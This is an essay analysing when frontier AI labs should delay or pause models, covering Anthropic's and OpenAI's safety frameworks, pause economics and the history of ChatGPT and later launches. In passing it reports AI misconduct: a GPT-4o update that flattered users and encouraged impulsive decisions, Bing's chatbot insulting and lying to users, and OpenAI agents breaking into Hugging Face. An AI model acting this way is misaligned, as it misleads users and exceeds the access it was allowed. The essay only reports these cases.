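Restraint might still matter if alignment turned out to be easy. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that labs could fail even in that case. His title refers to a graph by Chris Olah of Anthropic that shows a range of views on how hard alignment is, with the steam engine near the easy end. Hubinger had written that if labs only need to train away bad behavior that is easy to detect, they are "very much up to that challenge".

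Dickens recounts that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle 71 years later. Cugnot left out brakes, which pumps had never needed, and allegedly drove the vehicle into a wall. Dickens imagines a lab that aligns one model properly and then scales up to superintelligence. The old techniques need only small changes to work on the new system, but the lab gets no second try, as Yudkowsky had warned.

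He also imagines a lab that knows exactly how to align a superintelligence but doesn't take the time to do it, because its leaders fear a competitor or want power.

Several readers objected to the story about the failed techniques, arguing that if methods stop working on stronger systems, alignment isn't easy in the sense Olah meant. One made the optimists' point about gradual progress and added that Dickens had shown only that a new kind of failure is possible at each step, although his title uses the word "likely". These are good objections, and they make the story look like a version of the science-first view.

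They don't apply to a lab that rushes, where the science exists but the organization fails to use it. A delay would also do the most good in this case, since a few months of easy work would remove most of the risk and r would be close to 1. Dickens gives no evidence of how likely such a rush is, beyond his opinion that no frontier company has credibly shown it would do the right thing. For comparison, he puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over.

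### If delay teaches nothing

The case for holding a model back depends heavily on r. If researchers learn nothing during the delay, the model will be just as dangerous in six months and the lab will have spent $5 billion for no benefit. Only canceling the model would help. That would remove all of the risk, which in the example is worth $20 billion, but the lab would also give up everything the model would have earned, so a lab that was willing to wait might well refuse to cancel.

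Bostrom finds the longest waits worthwhile when safety research makes fairly slow but real progress. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and launching sooner is usually better if it is very slow, because waiting then achieves little. The exception is a system with an extremely high risk and almost no prospect of improvement, which should never be launched.

Gan tries to estimate r. He starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and treats the regulation as a 12-month pause during which safety research continues. To get that result, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later risk. In his model, danger accumulates as a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The pause lowers H from 1.386 to 0.511, which includes 0.018 for the risk that the existing AI model, which keeps running,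 causes a disaster. That makes r about 0.47, close to the favorable case in the earlier example.

However, Gan chose the 8.3% to fit the AI Futures Project's guess, and nobody has measured the real figure. If research were half as productive and the starting risk were still 75%, the same formula would give a risk of 57% after the pause and an r of about 0.24. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%.

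This uncertainty also affects regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) favors limiting the risk each company may pose, as judged by outside assessors. Gan asks whether a government could promise both such a limit and a delay to AI of no more than a year. In his scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That takes at least 17 of the lab's 30 months, even if the lab devotes all its computing power to it. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule or schedule of pauses would let the government keep both promises.

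Missing science therefore matters to the restraint view too, because a pause is worth much more if researchers can use it to learn something. Its value also depends on what the lab does with the time. Gan assumes that some safety knowledge comes from studying models already in use. On his figures, a lab that spends a pause serving customers learns at half its usual rate, while one that moves its research computers over to safety learns at more than twice that rate. Arnold's worry about idle staff is therefore partly a worry about how much a lab would learn during a pause.

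Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after a lab has a dangerous system, when researchers can study the system itself rather than weaker predecessors. He would therefore often move quickly to that point and then pause. This conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants labs not to build such systems, and it depends on the lab's ability to contain the system while studying it.

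### What else a delay can buy

Supporters of restraint can reply that a lab doesn't need a theory of alignment to make good use of a delay. It can make the model harder to steal, add monitoring and filters, and limit what the model can access. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, a delay of a few months also gives software makers time to fix them, which helps even if alignment research makes no progress.

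Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) take an economic approach to the question in *Technology Speed Limits*. People learn about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting for side effects to appear. Scaling up is risky because they may be unable to reverse it. Going slowly keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but it means losing benefits if the news turns out to be good. The news can come from outside the lab's own research. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that waiting also gives people time to write laws and develop protective technology, and they assume that harms become harder to fix as the technology spreads.

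The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly suggests that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to shift resources from that research to spreading existing AI or making further research safer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that even if AIs end up doing most of the alignment research, it still matters how much time they have at each stage.

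Like withholding a model altogether, such preparations help more against misuse than against misalignment. Defenders know roughly what to do about software flaws or stolen weights and mainly need time to do it, so r can be high. A long pause without new science might do very little against a misaligned superintelligence. A lab that says it is pausing to gain time should therefore be able to say which danger it has in mind and who will do what before the pause ends.

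Many people inside the labs want the option to slow down. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 people had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir. Both companies' chief scientists signed. The statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted, says that society may need to buy time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", and that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

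## The view that competition decides, whatever the culture

Some observers think the competitive pressure described in *Pacing the Frontier* determines what labs do, however careful their staff are. A lab that stops alone loses customers, researchers and investors to its rivals. The rivals then build the same kind of system a few months later, perhaps with weaker safeguards, so the lab has given up its position and nobody is any safer. Because the lab's managers expect this outcome, they do not stop.

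Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but anyone who does so alone loses out. The same reasoning applies to countries. American labs and officials fear that stopping alone would give China the lead, and roughly 40% of the stock market depends on investors' expectations for AI.

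### Adding rivals to the calculation

The earlier inequality left rivals out. Let s be the share of the risk that rivals would create anyway if the lab held its model back. The lab should then hold the model if

r × p × L × (1 − s) > the cost of the delay.

In the earlier example, a delay cost $5 billion and saved $10 billion on average by halving a 2% chance of a $1,000 billion loss. If s is 0.8, the delay saves only $2 billion, so the lab should go ahead. The same is true whenever s is above 0.5, even if the model, the test results and the managers' caution are unchanged.

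Competition can also raise the cost of a delay, because customers who leave may not come back. But a lab that thinks the danger is very large can justify going ahead only if it also thinks s is very high, meaning that its rivals would almost certainly cause the disaster anyway. Suppose that by waiting a year, the lab could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, the improvement the AI Futures Project expects from strict regulation. The delay would then save $350 billion. Even if the delay cost $20 billion, the lab should go ahead only if s were above about 0.94.

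### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It later dropped that promise and gave competition as the reason, which is the best evidence for the competition view.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point out that the promise was always weaker than it sounded. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, which it kept in a footnote. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also urge the US government to regulate.

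Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

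Anthropic thinks such a pause could leave the world less safe, which would require rivals to add more risk than the lab removed (s above 1). If they added exactly as much, s would be 1 and the pause would achieve nothing. Rivals could add more if a more careless company took the lead, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The new policy's appendix about competitors still contains promises to delay. They cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

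Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a similarly strong argument, and it will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" to do so.

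The promises to delay apply when s is low, either because no rival is close or because the rivals are careful too. They don't apply when a rival is close and has weak safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the most likely situation and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead.

Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Labs keep many of their plans secret, so clear evidence about all the labs will be rare. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, the default is therefore now to go ahead instead of holding back.

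In April, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. This leaves the decision to the judgment of whoever is in charge, so culture might matter.

### Whether the change was justified

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the total risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the third option. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit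 that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

They were less troubled than other critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. That is a reasonable defense of the new policy's honesty, but anyone who makes it also accepts most of the view that competition decides.

GovAI's main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. Breaking the old promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. Pausing would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and could have pushed others to deal with the collective problem. GovAI doubts that anyone will react as strongly to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway.

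Williams and Freund also list promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval of every model above a certain capability. These would hurt Anthropic's competitive position much less than a pause would, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

Mowshowitz is much harsher, complaining that the policy sets no condition a model must meet before release and that Anthropic decides whether its own safety argument is strong. He argues that a company can always convince itself that its argument is strong if the release matters enough. He also fears that Anthropic will stop maintaining the physical ability to pause, and so won't even consider pausing. Arnold similarly argues that an organization has to prepare to stop long before it needs to.

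Mowshowitz overstates the case when he writes that Anthropic "can just release things", since the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve deployments. But outside the situations in the appendix, few rules would require the officer to refuse.

Six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from general sale, although no rule required it to. If competition decided everything, Anthropic would have sold whatever it built.

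### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI added a similar exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

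This is closer to Anthropic's old rule than to its new one, because OpenAI needs evidence to relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic now needs evidence before it has to strengthen them. The exception could still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If a rival has almost none, OpenAI could remain more protective with fairly weak ones, and its own staff would judge whether the overall risk had risen.

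### Attempts to change the incentives

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But the best choice for the lab in the numerical example depends on what its rivals do. If they carry on and s is 0.8, a delay saves $2 billion and the lab should go ahead. If they hold back, s falls to about 0, a delay saves $10 billion, and the lab should hold back too.

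Game theorists call this an assurance game. The players would cooperate if each were confident that the others would, so they need reliable information about one another more than they need punishments. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits this description. A lab that cares only about its own profits, or that sees a chance to win the market while everyone else waits, is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody would have to force it to stop.

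*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Reuters reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

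By July 29, the day after publication, the statement had more than 1,200 signatures. Dario Amodei signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reprints a count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing. Its absence matters because a single lab that stays out can keep s high for all the others.

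One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned another obstacle. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so labs that want to slow down together may need the government's permission as well as its help. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger and doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions could restrain machines that improve themselves.

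The labs have also proposed ways to measure one another's progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. If other labs did the same, Anthropic would have some of the evidence about competitors that its policy requires.

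OpenAI went further and proposed limits. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that labs would slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reported that in November Pachocki suggested perplexity as an industry-wide measure.

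Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is e raised to the power of the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

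Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and praised competition for driving progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without those details, a cautious lab is no surer of what its rivals will do than it was before.

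Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Labs could also easily game a limit on loss, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

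That last objection is serious because a lab close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put the effort into RL instead, which OpenAI's staff already consider some of their riskiest work.

The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body might be able to deal with a lab that refuses to join a voluntary agreement.

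### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The US government had already shown that it could act alone to stop a lab. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes these events.

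Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Nolan, they made OpenAI delay the full release and divide the model into restricted tiers. This made it harder for one company to fill the gap left by the other. The government thereby lowered s in the inequality, which no lab could have done by pausing alone.

The order also shows the weakness of relying on officials. Nolan writes that the administration had few rules and offered little transparency when it restricted models. A lab that can't predict when the government will restrain its rivals still has to make its own decisions by guesswork.

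### How much of the risk rivals would create

The size of s depends heavily on the kind of harm. With misuse, attackers who can't get one lab's model may use another's. Suppose the danger builds evenly during a delay of d months, and a rival offers a comparable model after g months. If attackers switch at once, s is 0 when d is no more than g, and 1 − g/d when d is greater. With a rival three months behind, s is 0 for a three-month delay, 0.5 for six months and 0.8 for fifteen.

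Recent estimates put the gap at about this size. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public models with private weights. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Other companies that keep their weights private may be even closer to the best models. Competition is therefore a weak argument against a pause of a few weeks, but a much stronger one against a pause of a year.

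Even a short delay before rivals catch up can be useful. OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier, and Brockman has described a limited "defenders window" in which frontier AI can help defenders. A lab that gives its model only to defenders during that window can help them fix flaws before attackers have a model as good.

Misalignment is different, because when one lab avoids an accident, another lab doesn't cause it instead. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and if OpenAI had stopped running them earlier, no rival would have caused the same break-in.

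Suppose two labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The total chance is 3.96%, and it falls to 2% if one lab stops. That lab has removed nearly all of its own 2% risk, except for the 0.04% chance that both labs would have caused a catastrophe. When the risks are independent like this, s is the chance that rivals cause the catastrophe anyway, here 0.02.

For s to reach 0.8, a lab would have to think its rivals 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky might accept a figure like that, but Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Even if all of that risk came from Anthropic's rivals, s would be 0.25, and the delay in the example would still save $7.5 billion and cost $5 billion.

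The value of s for misalignment could still be high for two reasons. Labs may use such similar methods that their models share the same flaw, in which case their failures aren't independent and stopping one lab removes less of the total risk. A pause might also put a more careless company in the lead, as Anthropic fears. Both are plausible, but a manager who appeals to competition should say which one applies.

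### Whether pauses spread, and what they cost

A pause is worth more if rivals are likely to follow. Suppose again that s is 0.8 if they carry on and 0 if they pause too. A $5 billion delay is then worthwhile if the chance that they follow is above 37.5%. Nobody has measured that chance, and there have been too few pauses to estimate it from.

Labs do copy each other's smaller steps. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures within about two weeks of Pachocki publishing OpenAI's. But a lab gives up far less by writing a policy or releasing a graph than by stopping a training run. Copying can also weaken safety. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to loosen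 their own.

A lab may also influence its rivals through the government. Axios traces the Trump administration's new role as gatekeeper to Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could do. A few months later, officials acting in that role restricted OpenAI's release.

The disadvantages of waiting are easier to see, though only for short delays. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale in April and then lost the use of two models for 19 days in June. In December both companies were still among the leaders. Neither had paused alone for six months or a year, and the competition argument is strongest against pauses of that length.

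## How ChatGPT and later launches were approved

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, partly because its leaders feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. People who worked on the launch have since described it in interviews, and former directors have described it in court. By most accounts, the staff expected few people to notice the launch.

### The decision to launch

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team put a similar conversational interface on GPT-3.5, an existing OpenAI language model. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a debate over whether to turn it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, wanted to keep it general.

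In the fall of 2022, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in favor of more specialized products, according to a Forbes report that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. They changed their minds in November, after the specialized products had failed to catch on inside the company and tools like the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had thought the chatbot was really useful.

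Some OpenAI staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, a much stronger model still in preparation. Others wanted to polish the chatbot first, because Meta had just withdrawn a bot called Galactica after it produced false research. Schulman and Altman thought it was important to release AI to the public quickly. In mid-November, Schulman decided to launch on November 30, and the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans.

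These objections were about quality, but The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that a few employees had also worried about safety. They thought OpenAI was already stretched by its work on GPT-4 and wasn't ready for a chatbot that might bring new risks. The company had not finished its tool for monitoring how people used its products. Other employees thought GPT-3.5 had gone through enough testing, and their view prevailed.

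The Atlantic also reported a rumor inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) similarly found that executives feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out, so they released an older model and used it to collect feedback. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, didn't mention rivals when she described the decision in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. She recalled that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and planned to spend six months on its alignment and safety. She said ChatGPT was originally meant to get feedback from researchers that would help with this work.

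Both motives may have been real. But OpenAI could have collected researchers' feedback through a closed trial, so fear of a rival better explains the hurry and the open access.

### What the testers checked

The team had shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, roughly a tenth of whom used it every day. Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that by mid-November most of the system was ready but nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team therefore spent much of the last two weeks before launch on red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults.

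For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people involved. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, recalled that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did the same. These testers got it to produce some unwanted answers. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds of answers, so the risk of releasing ChatGPT as a research preview "felt fine".

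Schulman was most worried that the chatbot would make things up. His standard was that it should be more factual and safer than the language models people could already use. OpenAI's tests, which he called limited, suggested that it was slightly better, and the company released it.

This was an argument about marginal risk, like the ones in the safety frameworks that labs wrote later. It had a good basis, since software developers had been using the same basic models for most of a year. However, it was a comparison of the models that left out how many people would use them. If one user in 10,000 gets dangerous advice, that is 10 people out of 100,000 users, but 3,000 out of the 30 million that ChatGPT had two months after its launch.

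ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned for an audience of that size. Some employees had a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, which others called wildly optimistic. These may have been two different polls, or people may remember the same one differently.

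Agarwal told Heaven that many problems OpenAI already knew about had become critical because ChatGPT was so popular. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, said he would not have launched it just before a holiday week if he had known it would be a big deal.

The Atlantic also found that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realize ChatGPT had launched. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's memory of everybody trying to break the model, unless some people tested a prototype without knowing when it would be released. If the report is right, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without asking some of its safety staff whether it should.

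### The "low-key research preview"

OpenAI's staff called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" because that was what they expected it to be. The description also made the launch seem too small to need much review.

OpenAI did not publish its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, until December 2023. In 2022 it had no rules under which a test result would trigger a review, so people had to judge whether a launch was new or risky enough to need one. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine potentially risky models before release. But Agarwal said her colleagues had not thought of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk". A preview of familiar technology for a small audience would not have seemed to need special scrutiny.

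The weak point in this reasoning was the forecast of a small audience. It made the launch look minor, so it seemed unnecessary to check the forecast or ask what would happen if it was wrong. The people in charge could treat the launch as routine without overruling a safety reviewer, and a company's habits can easily influence a decision this way without anyone noticing.

The label may also help explain why the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which was supposed to oversee the company, heard nothing about the launch beforehand. Helen Toner, then a director, said on a podcast in 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She repeated this in testimony that jurors saw in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch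 on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she gave it as an example of how little the directors were told in general.

Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who reported live from the trial, wrote that Toner was not surprised. She was used to the board not knowing much, and had come to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she has worked for Musk and has four children with him, but Tasha McCauley, a third director, also testified that Altman had failed to tell the board.

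Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner left, have defended the company. According to Business Insider, they wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. If the staff expected a few tens of thousands of users, Altman could reasonably have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board. But if he regularly told the directors about small products, leaving this one out would be odd.

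Altman's announcement on the day of the launch supports both sides. He called ChatGPT "very much a research release", but also predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal". If he believed this, he had some reason to tell the board about the first public test of that prediction. The directors also couldn't question whether the launch was minor, because they didn't know it was coming.

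### The Bing test in India

ChatGPT's makers had little reason to think they needed a formal procedure like the Deployment Safety Board. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and before the board had approved the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test.

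In this case OpenAI objected, and Microsoft overrode the objection because it controlled Bing and could go ahead without anyone's permission. The episode is therefore better evidence of Microsoft's habits and the joint board's weakness than of a preference for launching at OpenAI.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, testified that the model had not posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she thought the company needed safety processes that people followed reliably, because the technology would become more powerful. This is a reasonable argument for following the rules even when a particular model seems harmless. It is hard to win inside a company, though, because following the rules delays a launch now, while the benefit comes only with some later, more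 dangerous model.

OpenAI had similar trouble with the wider launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of using an unreleased version of GPT-4. OpenAI had good evidence but no way to make Microsoft act on it, and Microsoft launched anyway. Within days, users found that the chatbot could insult and lie to them, and Microsoft restricted it.

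The India test was one of the reasons the nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, although he was back within days and Toner and two other directors left. That month, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade to GPT-4, without a review by the Deployment Safety Board. Local News Matters (2026) reports Toner's testimony that Altman told the directors the model did not need one. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about this launch.

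By then OpenAI had more procedures than when it launched ChatGPT, and Toner thought the safety board's methods had become "less slapdash". But the decision about GPT-4 Turbo again depended on whether a new product needed review. A review board can't block a model it never sees, so whoever decides which models it reviews has considerable power over the outcome. Toner was still worried about the board's "fragility" when she testified.

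### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which can handle speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. This time the company did test the model under its new framework, but Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that it invited staff to a launch party before the safety team had run its tests, and that the team then had to finish them in less than a week.

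The people who complained about this did so anonymously. They cited the schedule as evidence, rather than a dangerous result that managers had ignored. An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had not cut corners.

Both accounts could be true. A team may be able to run every required test in a week, especially if it expects the model to be well below the danger thresholds. But it will have little time to investigate a strange result, and everyone will know which outcome the company is hoping for. OpenAI could have postponed the party, but because the model passed, nobody can tell whether it would have done so after a bad result.

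The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have rushed because it was reckless, or because its managers thought people were exaggerating the dangers of current AI. The second explanation is more charitable and perhaps more likely, but Arnold's warning about people who don't believe in the danger suggests that it still involves culture. A framework can't make managers curious about the results of the tests it requires.

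### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people who still had the old version. Those with the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said its behavior felt slightly off.

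OpenAI had to choose between acting on good test results and acting on its testers' vague feeling that something was wrong. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so the testers could not back up their impression with a number. The company decided to launch because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had begun to train ChatGPT with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI now thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The measurements were less reassuring than they looked, because people often like flattery, and a model that has learned to flatter them may also do well in an A/B test of whether they like it.

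An invented example shows how expert testers' vague feeling that something is off can be much better evidence than a good A/B test score. Suppose 10% of updates make a model too flattering, and 90% of those pass the A/B test, compared with 80% of the sound updates. Passing the test then raises the chance that an update is too flattering only slightly, from 10% to about 11%. Now suppose the testers feel that something is off with 60% of the flattering updates and only 15% of the sound ones. If they have that feeling about an update that passed, the chance rises to about 33%.

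OpenAI's managers didn't have figures like these, and testers who dislike every change would deserve less attention. Still, the company changed its procedure in line with the example. It said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements were good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it had expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI concluded in its post that no launch is really small, which it could have learned from launching ChatGPT.

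### How much of this was culture

Some former employees say OpenAI came to favor launching products. Campbell joined in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team. She testified that when she arrived, OpenAI was focused on research and people often talked about AGI and safety, but that it became more like a product company. Leike resigned the month GPT-4o launched and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

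At different times, the people in charge of the launches gave more weight to a rumor about a rival, a date on the calendar or users' approval than to their colleagues' doubts. A company with other priorities could have waited a few weeks for better evidence without having to solve any scientific problem. Waiting would probably have prevented the mistake in the April 2025 update.

But even a cautious company might have launched ChatGPT, since a chatbot running on a model people could already use was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI also wasn't always in a hurry. According to Murati, it was spending six months on the safety of GPT-4 at the time, and it apparently urged Microsoft to wait too.

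Campbell worries that skipping a review when little is at stake sets a precedent for skipping it when a lot is. These launches can't confirm that or rule it out, because hardly anyone at OpenAI thought the models could do great harm. People may become more careful when they are frightened, or they may have lost the habit of stopping for a review.

The witnesses also knew that the product had become one of the most successful in history, which makes it easier to find the launch reckless or the failure to tell the board outrageous. Many of the accounts date from years later, and some come from a trial in which Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Reporters in the same courtroom disagreed about what Toner meant when she said she was used to the board not being informed. Robertson and colleagues connected the remark with ChatGPT, while Local News Matters connected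 it with GPT-4.

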